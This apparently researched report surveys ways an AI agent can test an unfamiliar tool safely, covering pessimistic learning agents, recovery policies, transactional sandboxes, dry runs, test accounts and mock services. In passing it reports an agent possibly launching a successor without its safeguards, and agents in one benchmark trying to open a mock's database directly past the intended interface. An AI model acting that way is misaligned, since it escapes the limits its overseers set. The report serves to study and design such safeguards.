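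The safety theorem covers events that a computer program can recognise from the record of the agent's actions and observations. If *L* is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes such an event before a mentor has, because the prior includes worlds that match everything seen so far but give −*L* forever once the event occurs. The agent cannot rule these worlds out from experience, since the event has never happened. The prior gives them less probability when the program that recognises the event is longer, so more complicated events need a larger *L*. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit of program, so 20 more bits require an *L* about a million times larger.

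"The agent calls sync_contacts" is a simple event, so with a large enough *L* a mentor would have to make the first call. Mentors might have to make more than one. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum for an event, the bound implies that mentors must cause the event at least 36 times before the agent can. This suits tools, since one trial without problems is often weak evidence that a tool is safe.

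The theorem is weaker for hidden side effects. If sync_contacts emails 412 people and returns "ok", the record contains the call but not the emails. Once mentors have made enough calls, the theorem does not rule out the agent sending more such emails. The agent can also be too cautious, because it treats harmless novelty like any other and might have to wait for a mentor before calling get_weather. The mentor's task is at least fairly easy, because the mentor only needs to know one safe action, such as leaving the tool alone, rather than recognise every dangerous one.

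No computer can run this agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested an approximation. They also warn that the agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it. An agent with tools can sometimes launch another agent with a single call.

### What pessimism costs when most worlds are safe

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of pessimism. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities open without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the action with the best worst case. The researchers tested one on a "trap bandit", a repeated choice between two arms. One arm gives 1 point with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, but the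 agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while ordinary Bayesian agents started with a specific one.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
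| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster far more often than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the danger, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. When only 1% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times that of the accurate Bayesian agent. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 points on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices.

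A median doesn't reflect rare catastrophes. If each catastrophe in the last row meant a loss of 1,000 points and no run had more than one, catastrophes would add an average loss of 15 points per run. The Bayesian agent would still do better, but by much less than the medians suggest. If each catastrophe meant a larger loss, the Bayesian agent could do worse even at the same catastrophe rate.

The bandit is also much simpler than a live system. An agent that loses 1,000 points goes on to the next round with the same two arms, and it cannot abstain. Even the pessimistic agent had to try the arms to learn which one was dangerous, and this led to some catastrophes. For tools, the results suggest reserving worst-case reasoning for calls that might change something, since an agent that assumed the worst about every lookup would give up a lot for little protection.

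### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Sometimes the agent already has a safe but slow way to do its job. For the address book, this might be a familiar tool that adds one contact at a time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build a method called SOOPER on such a starting policy. The method limits the total harm the agent may cause in each episode (one attempt, ending with a reset). Before trying a new action, the agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and following the starting policy from then on. If the total is below the limit, it takes the new action. Otherwise it switches to the starting policy.

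Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the pessimistic estimate is that the new action followed by the old policy would use at most 5 more, the agent can go ahead. If the estimate is 7, it falls back to the old policy. The estimate is high where the agent's model of the environment is uncertain, and it drops as the agent collects data.

The agent explores more boldly inside the learned model, where it gets a bonus for visiting uncertain regions. A simulated run ends wherever the old policy would have taken over in reality. This encourages the agent to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger the old policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode and that its average regret approaches zero.

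They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three obstacles, starting from a policy developed in a simulator. In all five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout training, and it eventually earned roughly twice the reward of the starting policy. The car runs at 60 control steps per second, which is far too fast for a person to answer questions but slow enough for an automatic fallback to respond.

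The proofs require a starting policy that is safe from every state, smooth dynamics and repeated resets. Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single run without resets as an open problem. The limit is on expected cost, so it could permit a small chance of a very large loss unless developers set the costs and budget with that in mind.

With sync_contacts, the agent can always finish the job using the familiar tool, but that tool cannot retrieve an email or restore a deleted entry. Before the first call, a properly pessimistic estimate would have to include the possible loss of the address book. The agent would then keep adding contacts one by one until it had evidence from something other than that call that the new tool was safe. This works well for forty contacts but is very slow for forty thousand.

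### When the recovery policy fails

A fallback can also take over after the agent gets into difficulty. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a simulated walking robot learns under a main policy until it leaves a region that the designers consider safe, for example by tilting too far. A separate recovery policy then tries to bring it back upright. This complicates training because the record mixes the actions of two policies. *SafeExplorer* credits the main policy only for its own actions, and teaches it to imitate the recovery policy only where the recovery succeeded.

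The researchers compared this with PPO, a standard training method, and with an adaptation of an earlier method called Recovery RL that used the same recovery policies. The table gives the average number of falls during training.

| Robot | PPO, no recovery | Recovery RL, adapted | SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 1,298 | 15 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 51,987 | 866 |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 1,753 | 830 |

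The Ant results are the most relevant to unreliable backups because Ant's recovery policy was weak, and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. The adapted Recovery RL agent fell more often than an agent with no recovery policy. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, methods that only react with a recovery policy keep returning to dangerous states, where recovery keeps failing. SafeExplorer's agent learned to stay upright by itself, and it still performed well when the recovery policy was switched off after training, although it sometimes fell. CPO, which penalises falls and uses no recovery policy, also reduced falls, with 838 on Ant, but it earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward.

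These reductions also leave out the falls needed to train the recovery policies. When Daneshmand and colleagues count those falls against a single training run, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrinks from 43-fold to twofold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies led SafeExplorer to about three times as many falls as PPO. The researchers therefore recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before training with it.

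The same advice applies to a script that restores an address book. Before an agent relies on it, someone should run it on a copy and check that it doesn't erase other people's recent changes. If the script failed as often as the Ant's recovery policy, an agent that needed it a hundred times would cause about nine permanent losses.

A robot also tilts before it falls, which gives the recovery policy time to act. Many tool calls leave no such time. For those calls, a recovery policy could prevent the damage only if something held back the call's effects until the agent or a person had inspected them.

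## Sandboxes that hold back a call's effects

A sandbox can run a call on a copy of the data and queue any outgoing messages, so that the agent or a person can inspect the effects before they become real. If the effects are harmful, the sandbox discards them. For a tool that works on local files, this can bring exposure close to zero and still reveal most of what the tool does. It reveals much less when the tool passes the work to a remote service.

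### The procedure, step by step

Suppose first that sync_contacts is an ordinary program on the company's own server. It stores the address book in a local file and sends invitations through the company's mail server.

1. The sandbox takes a snapshot of the address book, with all 412 entries, and of anything else the program can change.
2. It runs the program on a copy, which looks the same to the program as the original.
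3. It records which files the program reads and which ones it changes or deletes.
4. When the program tries to send an email, the sandbox puts the message in a queue and replies that it has accepted it.
5. The agent, a person or a set of automatic rules inspects the result. Here, the copy might contain a single entry, and the queue might hold 412 emails.
6. If the effects are acceptable, the sandbox applies the changes to the real address book and sends the emails. Otherwise it throws both away.

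Since nothing takes effect before the inspection, the agent can use the forty real contacts instead of an invented one, so the inspected changes are the same ones the sandbox later applies.

Copying everything before each call would be slow, so most such sandboxes use copy-on-write, which copies only what the program changes. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a file system called BranchFS that works this way. When a program first modifies a file, BranchFS copies that file into a separate layer and makes the change there. Unmodified files are still read from the original. If the program deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker in the layer so that the file seems to be gone, although the original is intact. BranchFS copies the layer back if the changes are accepted and deletes it if they are rejected. Setting up a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original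 held 100 files or 10,000.

A running program also keeps information in memory, so a sandbox that restores only files can leave the program working with contents that no longer exist on disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and memory together, in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two existing sandboxes. The sandbox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the coding tasks the researchers measured, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of its files.

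A rollback should undo the test's effects but keep the agent's own record of the test. If it also returns the agent to its state before the test, the agent forgets what it learned. The agent may also do further harm if an effect escaped the sandbox. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how a rollback can erase the record of a call whose outside effect persists, so that the agent repeats the call. For example, if a test emailed 412 people, the agent could email them again.

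Snapshots cannot replace the queue in step 4. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out that restoring files does not "un-send" a web request. If an agent has rented a cloud server, for example, shutting it down takes a second request. BranchFS cannot undo outside actions either, so Wang and Zheng propose buffering them until somebody accepts the branch.

### Cordon: inspecting a whole task at once

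*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the copy and the queue in one system between an agent and its tools. It treats a whole task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. For messages to the outside world, it can guarantee only that none leaves before the task has been inspected. Cordon inspects whole tasks because calls that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step is routine, but the posted summary might contain the key.

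Cordon puts changes to files into what Chen and colleagues call shadow state, a private version that later calls in the same task can read but nobody else can see. Messages go into an effect outbox, which records each message's destination, its content, the earlier results the content was based on, and whether the agent has permission to send it. To run a shell command, Cordon copies the working folder, cuts off network access by default, and afterwards lists the files the command created, changed or deleted.

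Finally, Cordon validates the task by comparing all of this with the user's request, the agent's permissions and a set of rules. If the task passes, Cordon commits it by applying the shadow state and releasing the messages. If not, it aborts the task and discards both. When a rule requires a person's approval, Cordon holds the message in the outbox. After a crash, Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, which reduces the risk of duplicate invitations.

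Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which pair nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14, noticed 5 too late and missed 26.

In one of these cases, which resembles the problem with sync_contacts, a cleanup command deletes many files inside a folder that the agent is allowed to change. A sandbox that checks only the files' location lets the command through. Cordon ran the command on the shadow copy, found more deletions than its limit allowed, and discarded them.

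The researchers built the workflows themselves, and Cordon's own rules define what counts as a violation. The result therefore shows that the mechanism works on the risks it was designed for, but it is weaker evidence about risks that no rule covers. The rules did not seem to hinder harmless work. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents solved 90% and 100% of tasks with Cordon, and 87.5% and 100% without it.

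A separate test measured recovery from five scripted mistakes, each repeated three times. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in all 15 trials. Coding agents often rely on Git, a program that tracks versions of files, for recovery. Two common Git commands left a median of 73 unwanted differences because they ignore untracked files, and the agent could not resume work in any trial. Adding a cleanup command let it resume in 12 trials. The other three were all in the task where a mistake had changed a file's permissions. Cordon recovered in more trials than the Git methods but took longer overall, at 179 milliseconds compared with 100 to 111, including the failed step and a check that work could resume.

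Cordon covers only operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. It also relies on a specification of what each tool reads, changes and sends. If a tool has no specification, Cordon either blocks the call or records it as a violation. This is a problem for unfamiliar tools, because the agent is running the test to learn what the specification would contain. Local commands are easier, because Cordon can find their file changes by comparing the folder before and after.

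### Atomix: when an effect may leave

Cordon focuses mostly on whether a task's effects are acceptable. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a few months earlier, focuses on when they may become permanent. It handles effects differently depending on whether they can be undone or delayed.

| Type of effect | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task fails |
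|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | The change waits, and the agent gets an acknowledgement | Atomix discards the change |
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | The reservation happens, and the agent gets the real reply | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | The email waits, and the agent gets an acknowledgement | Atomix discards the email |

An agent that books a holiday therefore makes real reservations for the flight, hotel and car, while Atomix holds back the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and never sends the email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, so "reversible" here includes effects that can be compensated for but not fully undone.

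Timing matters most when several agents share the same data. Atomix gives each group of effects a number *e*, which marks its place in the order of work. For each resource *r*, such as an address book, it keeps a marker called a frontier, which moves forward only when earlier work on that resource has finished. The effects may leave only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*

for every resource that the group has read or may change. Suppose one agent, at position 7, is removing former customers from the address book. A second agent, at position 8, has already read the old list and queued an email to everyone on it. The emails wait until the first agent has finished. Atomix then finds that the list has changed, discards the emails and has the second agent start again from the new list.

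Mohammadi and colleagues tested the queue in 500 trials in which a task failed or became outdated and its message should never have gone out.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix with the message put in the wrong class | 300 |
| Undoing effects afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

All methods delivered the 500 messages that should have gone out. Two older techniques also let no wrong messages through, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

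Atomix was only slightly better than checkpoints at recovering from faults. The researchers tested agents on customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), and agents that restored a checkpoint finished 16 (53%). With the six other methods, agents finished between 0% and 7%. Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is therefore that it holds back irreversible messages.

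For unfamiliar tools, the 300 messages sent because of a wrong label are the most worrying result. The developer has to label the tool before the first call, when the agent may not know whether sync_contacts sends email. Labeling it irreversible makes the test safe, but the agent gets only an acknowledgement from the queue. If the tool is labeled reversible, the agent gets its real reply, but the call also has its real effects. A more cautious label therefore lowers both the exposure and the detection rate.

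Releasing the queue can also fail partway. Atomix sends irreversible messages one after another, and no system at this level can make independent outside services accept either all of them or none. If the mail server fails after sending 200 of 412 invitations, those 200 can't be recalled. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which messages went out.

### TomasuLLM: checking that a trial is still current

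Inspecting a trial takes time, and colleagues may edit the real address book in the meantime. Applying the old result could then erase their work. BranchFS prevents this by making the original read-only while a branch exists, which would be a nuisance with a company-wide address book. Another solution is to check, just before applying the result, that nothing the call read has changed.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, use this check to make coding agents faster. Such agents often wait for slow tools, such as a program that tests their code. TomasuLLM uses a small model to predict the agent's next calls and runs them in advance on private copies. When the agent reaches the point where it would make a predicted call, the system reuses the result only if

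*V*<sub>reuse</sub> = *V*<sub>act</sub> ∧ *V*<sub>dep</sub> ∧ *V*<sub>record</sub> ∧ *V*<sub>effect</sub>

is true, meaning that all four of these checks succeed:

- *V*<sub>act</sub>: the agent has asked for exactly the predicted call.
- *V*<sub>dep</sub>: the files that the call read have not changed, and any file that it looked for and did not find is still missing.
- *V*<sub>record</sub>: the recorded output is complete and has the expected form.
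- *V*<sub>effect</sub>: the system can still apply the call's changes and get the same result.

If a check fails, TomasuLLM discards the trial and runs the call normally. In one session, it ran a syntax check on a file in advance, but the agent then edited the file. The second check detected the change, so TomasuLLM repeated the syntax check on the new version.

TomasuLLM made agents 1.31, 1.35 and 1.27 times as fast on three sets of programming tasks. The researchers audited 4,010 reuse decisions and found no wrongly accepted results, so the true rate of such errors is probably below 0.075%. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a renamed folder, and the system caught all of them. It used about 2.1 seconds of extra computing for every second it saved.

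A check like this would invalidate Monday's trial of sync_contacts as soon as a colleague added a customer on Wednesday. The agent would have to repeat the trial on a fresh copy, which takes little effort if the copy is local.

TomasuLLM does not make a call in advance if it cannot capture everything the call depends on or changes. It treats such calls, which include network messages and calls to outside services, as barriers and waits for the agent to request them. This makes sense for a system designed to save time, because it loses only the time it would have saved by starting the call early. But a barrier does not help an agent find out what an outside service does.

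### Finding effects in the code

Another way to learn about a tool's effects is to analyse its code without running it. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that is described only as writing text to a file but also sends usage statistics over the network. Their program lists every kind of effect that a tool's code could have. Before a call, the agent's application compares this list with a policy and blocks the call if any effect would break the policy.

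Such an analysis considers everything the code could do, so it flags a tool that might write outside the permitted folder even if the planned call would not. Adam and colleagues therefore ask tool developers to wrap each sensitive operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual folder or web domain during the call. They compared this combination with simpler protections in three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one.

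| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often the method fails, and the prototype handles only tools written in Rust. But code analysis can't cause harm, because it doesn't run the tool. For a local sync_contacts, it could show that the program can delete entries and send email, which would be a good reason to ask the administrator or use a sandbox. If an outside service does the deleting, the tool's code shows only that it contacts that service. Adam and colleagues' system can allow or block a web domain, but it cannot distinguish a request that reads data there from one that changes it.

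### Trial and backtracking on websites

Agents that use a web browser face a similar difficulty, because most of what they act on belongs to someone else. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores several paths through a website and returns to an earlier page when a path looks unpromising. The paper distinguishes temporary state, such as the contents of a page and the open tabs, from persistent state, which includes cookies, data stored in the browser and everything on the website's server.

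To return to an earlier page, WebOperator opens a second tab. It loads the nearest page it can reliably reach by URL, then repeats the steps the agent took from there, such as scrolling or filling in a form. Before each step, it compares the page with a snapshot from the first visit. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the page in the main tab as it was. If every page matches its snapshot, the agent continues from the restored page.

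Each tab has its own copy of the page, so a half-completed form in the first tab survives whatever the agent types in the second. But both tabs normally use the same cookies, so the website treats them as the same logged-in user. If the agent presses a "Sync contacts" button in the second tab, the service changes the account's only address book, and closing the tab does not bring back the 412 entries. A private window with its own cookies would not help either if the agent logged in to the same account.

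WebOperator therefore has to recognise actions that change persistent state. Before a click, a simple rule treats most buttons as risky and links as safe. After the click, WebOperator checks the type of request the browser sent. GET requests usually fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually change something. If the click changed something, WebOperator stops returning to earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one. This keeps the agent from relying on outdated pages, but it happens too late to prevent the change.

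The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions the first flagged, so the first check raises many false alarms. Missing a harmful action would be worse, and both checks would do so if a website cancelled a subscription through an ordinary link that sends a GET request, because they would classify the click as safe.

WebOperator, using GPT-4o, solved 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Dihan and colleagues added its parts one by one on a subset of 155 tasks. Adding search with simple backtracking lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, while the complete system reached 60.0%. Most of the improvement came from a better rule for choosing actions, which puts off risky ones. Adding the second tab solved only two more tasks, so there is little evidence that it matters much for success.

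In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method that reopens the address of an earlier page. On one set of tasks on live websites, it raised a Llama model's success rate from 38.1% to 44.3%. They acknowledge that many real actions are much harder or impossible to undo.

### Testing a tool that calls a remote service

Now suppose sync_contacts is a small program that sends its list to an outside company, which stores the address book. The agent tests it with one invented contact, and the sandbox follows the same six steps.

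The first step fails because the sandbox cannot take a snapshot of another company's database. The program then runs normally but finds no local address book to change, so the record of reads and writes is almost empty. When it tries to send the contact, the sandbox queues the request and returns an acknowledgement. At the inspection, the agent sees a destination and one invented contact, but no sign of the 412 entries that the service might delete. The last step is to discard the request, which leaves the agent not knowing whether the service would delete those entries, or to release it, which is the same as making the live test call.

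The agent still learns from the trial that the tool sends contacts to an outside company, which may be reason enough to stop. The request might also contain a setting that the tool's description leaves out, such as "mode: replace". But the agent sees only what the tool would send and has to guess what the service would do with it.

How much a held-back test reveals depends on where the decision to delete is made.

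| Version of sync_contacts | What the test reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A local program changes a local file | 412 deletions and any queued emails | What recipients do with the emails |
| A local program compares the lists, and a remote service stores them | 412 requests to delete an entry, if the program could first download the current list | Anything else the service does when it deletes an entry |
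| A remote service compares the lists | One request with one contact | Whether the service deletes entries, sends emails or charges money |

In the second version, the sandbox has to let the program download the current list. If it blocks that request too, the program may stop, or it may compare the invented contact with an empty list and find nothing to delete. Letting such requests through makes the test more realistic but less safe, since a request that seems only to read data can send information out of the sandbox or change something outside it.

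In the third version, the test has no exposure, but it also detects almost no deletions, so an agent that went ahead afterwards would be no better off than one that skipped the test.

The test could even mislead an agent that mistook the sandbox's acknowledgement for a reply from the service. If the agent noted "sync_contacts accepted the test contact", it would have recorded something that never happened, and it might trust the tool more as a result. The sandbox should therefore label its own replies clearly. A clear label does not help with a tool that needs several calls. If the second call requires an identifier that the service returns after the first, the agent cannot test the second while the first is still in the queue.

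In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) also commit an agent's work only after validation, and they name outside resources that don't support transactions as a central challenge. A sandbox around the agent cannot add this support on its own. For the agent to get an informative reply without real consequences, its call has to go to a simulation of the live service or to a test mode that the service's owner provides.

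## Test accounts, staging environments and dry runs

The owner of a remote service can offer a dry run, a test account or a staging environment, which lets an agent try a call without most of its real consequences. Each leaves something out, and if it leaves out the step that deletes entries or sends emails, the agent won't discover the harm in sync_contacts from the trial.

### Dry runs that check permission

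AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. As AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* explains, a developer can add a DryRun parameter to a request that would change something, such as one that terminates a server. EC2 then checks whether the caller has permission, without carrying out the request. It always replies with an error. According to the parameter's definition, AWS's *dryRun*, "DryRunOperation" means the caller has permission, and "UnauthorizedOperation" means it does not.

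If sync_contacts had such a mode, the agent would learn that it was allowed to submit the list, but not that the list would replace 412 entries. The dry run would have almost no exposure, but its detection rate would also be close to zero. It could even lead to harm if the agent took "allowed" to mean "safe".

In September 2026, AWS added a dry run feature to Kinesis Data Streams, its service for carrying records between programs. Before that, according to AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature to validate* (2026), customers often tested their permissions by sending a request designed to fail just after the permission check, such as a record larger than the maximum size. If AWS had raised that maximum, the request could have succeeded and put a junk record into the live stream. An agent might similarly test sync_contacts by sending it a contact with an invalid address,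 which would be safe only as long as the tool rejected it.

The new dry run checks permissions and parameters, and confirms that the stream exists. It doesn't check whether the caller may use an encrypted stream's key, according to AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run*. A request that passes the dry run can therefore still fail when the agent makes the actual call.

Even these limited dry runs have effects. In the AWS service that manages encryption keys, a dry run costs as much as a real request, appears in the audit log and counts towards the same quota, according to AWS's *Testing your permissions*. An agent that made thousands of them could use up the quota and delay the company's real requests.

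### Kubernetes stops before storage

Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, has a more informative dry run. When a request sets dryRun to "All", the server still validates it, merges it with the existing settings, fills in default values and runs the admission controllers, which can alter or reject the request. The server then returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. An agent could compare this object with the current one and notice that its update would remove a setting. Some values, such as random names, creation times and network addresses, will probably differ in the real call, so the agent shouldn't use them later.

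Some admission controllers call webhooks, which are programs outside the server. Kubernetes rejects a dry run if the request would trigger a webhook with side effects. Suppose a company's webhook records every new application in its billing system. Running it during a dry run would create a real billing record, but skipping it would make the preview less accurate. The webhook's author can avoid the rejection by changing the webhook to recognise dry runs and declaring that it has no side effects during them. The server relies on that declaration, so a wrongly labelled webhook would still create the billing record. Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-576*, lists several built-in controllers that could also have side effects, and calls for changing any that do.

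A dry run also misses some of the damage that a real deletion would cause. When somebody deletes an object, the server may first mark it for deletion, and other programs then start cleaning up. A dry run never stores the mark, so the agent doesn't see what the cleanup would remove.

A Kubernetes dry run requires the same permission as the real request, so an administrator can't use Kubernetes permissions to let an agent preview deletions without also letting it delete.

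### Terraform may run programs to make its preview

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes servers, databases and other infrastructure to match a written configuration. Its plan command lists the changes Terraform would make, and HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* states that planning does not change any resources. A similar preview of sync_contacts might read "1 to add, 412 to delete", so the agent would learn about the deletions before making the actual call.

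Terraform has to collect information to make the list, including from any data sources in the configuration, which look up things such as the identifier of an existing network. Terraform reads data sources during planning whenever it can, according to a forum reply to samuel-phan in *How to display when a Data Source is fetched during "terraform plan/apply"?* One type, called "external", gets its data by running a program that the configuration names. In *Data external runs before resource proxmox_vm_qemu*, lethargosapatheia asked why such a program ran before Terraform had created any virtual machines, and was told that Terraform evaluates data sources as early as possible.

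So a preview can execute code. HashiCorp's *Data Sources* says data sources are "intended to have no side-effects", but that depends on the people who write them following the rule. The developer who started the forum thread *Data source side effects* had planned one that stored settings in the program's memory each time Terraform read it. That effect is trivial, but an external program could just as easily send an email. According to a design document for Terraform, actions with externally visible side effects should wait until a user applies a plan, with "some historical exceptions". An agent that receives an unfamiliar configuration should therefore read it before running the plan command.

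A plan can also be inaccurate. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes plans that list changes Terraform never makes, because a data source depends on something that is about to change. These false alarms waste time, but they are safer than plans that leave out real changes. A plan can also go out of date, so HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it, in case somebody else has changed the system. Users can also save a plan and apply that saved version, so that Terraform makes only the changes it lists.

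### When the flag fails

Most dry runs differ from the real call by a single parameter. In Kubernetes, a request that ends in "?dryRun=All" is a dry run, but an agent that left off "=All" would make the change for real.

A tool that ignores parameters it doesn't recognise is just as dangerous, because it would carry out the request despite the flag. VRPlatform's *Dry Run Mode*, a developer page for a business API, describes a safer design in which the server rejects a dry-run request for any operation that doesn't support one. Before using a dry-run parameter, an agent should therefore check that the tool's schema lists it. Calling sync_contacts with a guessed "dry_run: true" carries the same risk as a real call.

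The AWS dry runs create another risk because they report success as an error, "DryRunOperation". An agent that mistook this for a failure might remove the dry-run parameter and try again, which would run the operation for real.

VRPlatform's dry run follows the same code path as a real write and then rolls back the database, so it can catch mistakes that a permission check would miss. A rollback can't unsend an email, though, so a tool built this way would have to avoid sending emails during a dry run.

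| Dry run | What runs | What the service skips | What a similar mode could show about sync_contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 | Permission check | The operation | The agent may call the tool |
| Kinesis | Checks of permissions, parameters and the stream's existence | Reading and writing data | The list has the right format |
| Kubernetes | Every stage up to storage | Storage and anything that follows it | The address book would have one entry |
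| Terraform | Lookups and a comparison with the current state | The listed changes | 412 deletions |
| VRPlatform | The real write path | Lasting changes to the database | 412 deletions |

Any of these designs could fail to reveal the emails. A dry run has to stop where side effects begin, so it can show an effect only if the software works it out beforehand and includes it in the reply. If the tool's owner has built this in, the agent gets a safe and informative preview. Otherwise, the agent learns little from a clean dry run about what the tool does after the preview stops.

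### Test accounts

A test account lets the agent go further, because the service simulates the consequences of an action instead of stopping before they occur. Stripe, a payments company, gives each business one set of secret keys for testing and another for live use. A developer with a test key can pay with the card number 4242 4242 4242 4242, and Stripe simulates a successful payment without charging anyone. Other card numbers simulate problems, such as a declined card.

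A test account solves a problem with outgoing queues, which can acknowledge a request but can't supply the service's reply. In a test account, a simulated payment has its own identifier, so the agent can then practise refunding it. No bank takes part, so the agent can learn how Stripe reports a declined card but not whether a particular customer's bank will decline their card.

Separate keys also protect against mistakes better than a flag does. An agent that has only a test key can't charge a real card, even if it forgets a parameter. For EC2, AWS recommends creating a test user and making requests as that user. Unlike a test key, a test user can still change real servers, because it is only an identity with its own permissions. AWS therefore tells developers to use the DryRun parameter as well when a request would create or change something. It also advises waiting five minutes after changing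 permissions before testing them, since an earlier test may reflect the old permissions.

Suppose the company behind sync_contacts offered test accounts. A new account would have no contacts to delete, so somebody would first have to add a few hundred invented ones, and the agent would have to count them after the test to check whether any were deleted. If the service turns off emails in test accounts, the agent will see no invitations even if the live tool sends 412.

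### Staging environments and mock services

A staging environment runs the real software on separate data, so it can reveal undocumented behaviour. A staging copy of the contacts service would run the syncing code on a copy of the address book, and a mail server that captured outgoing messages would show the invitations. The staging copy would still lack some things, such as the recipients' reactions and any outside company that has no test system. It is safe only if its data and credentials really are separate from the live ones.

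Few agents can count on having such a copy. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury discuss the obstacles in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). Fully testing an agent typically requires a deployed or nearly deployed system, and developers still lack practical tools for controlling outside services and for checking which files, database entries or services an agent has affected.

A cheaper option is a mock service, a separate program written to imitate the real one. It contains none of the original code, so it behaves like the original only where its developers knew what to imitate. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) includes five mocks, built to imitate Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. They keep their data in small databases, which the researchers save before each task and compare afterwards. Agents can delete emails or share files with the wrong people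 without affecting anyone. With full instructions, agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of attempts at the safety tasks, depending on the model and the software that ran it.

To make the mocks accurate, Li and colleagues recorded 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts and compared the real replies with the mocks' replies. They found 11 recurring classes of bug and fixed them all before the experiments. In the most common class, the mock returned a complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. An agent that learned to rely on the extra fields would fail on the real service. Other mocks returned an empty list in the wrong form, or left out items that every real account has.

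Most of these bugs affect the form of a reply. The tenth most frequent class matters most for test calls, because in it the mock's data changed differently from the real service's data. An agent could wrongly conclude from such a mock that an operation leaves other entries alone, when the live version changes them.

The researchers also documented 65 quirks, or surprising behaviours of the real services. Google Docs had 16, more than any other service, even though its API has only three methods. A small or simple-looking tool can therefore be hard to imitate. These services are among the most widely used and best documented in the world, so someone who wrote a mock of sync_contacts from its two-word description would probably miss much more.

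The mocks also vary in coverage. The Calendar mock implements all 38 of the real service's methods, but the Slack mock implements only 45 of 83, so an agent can't learn anything from it about the rest. The recordings also go out of date when a real service changes. Li and colleagues made or refreshed theirs within two weeks of the experiments, but a company that kept using the mocks would have to repeat the comparison after each change.

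An agent that opens a mock's database directly can also learn facts that no call to the live service would reveal. Some agents tried to do this with the mock Gmail, though they could not have done it with the real one. The researchers had removed the usual database program and restricted access to the files, and none of the attempts succeeded in 7,224 trials.

### When a language model plays the tool

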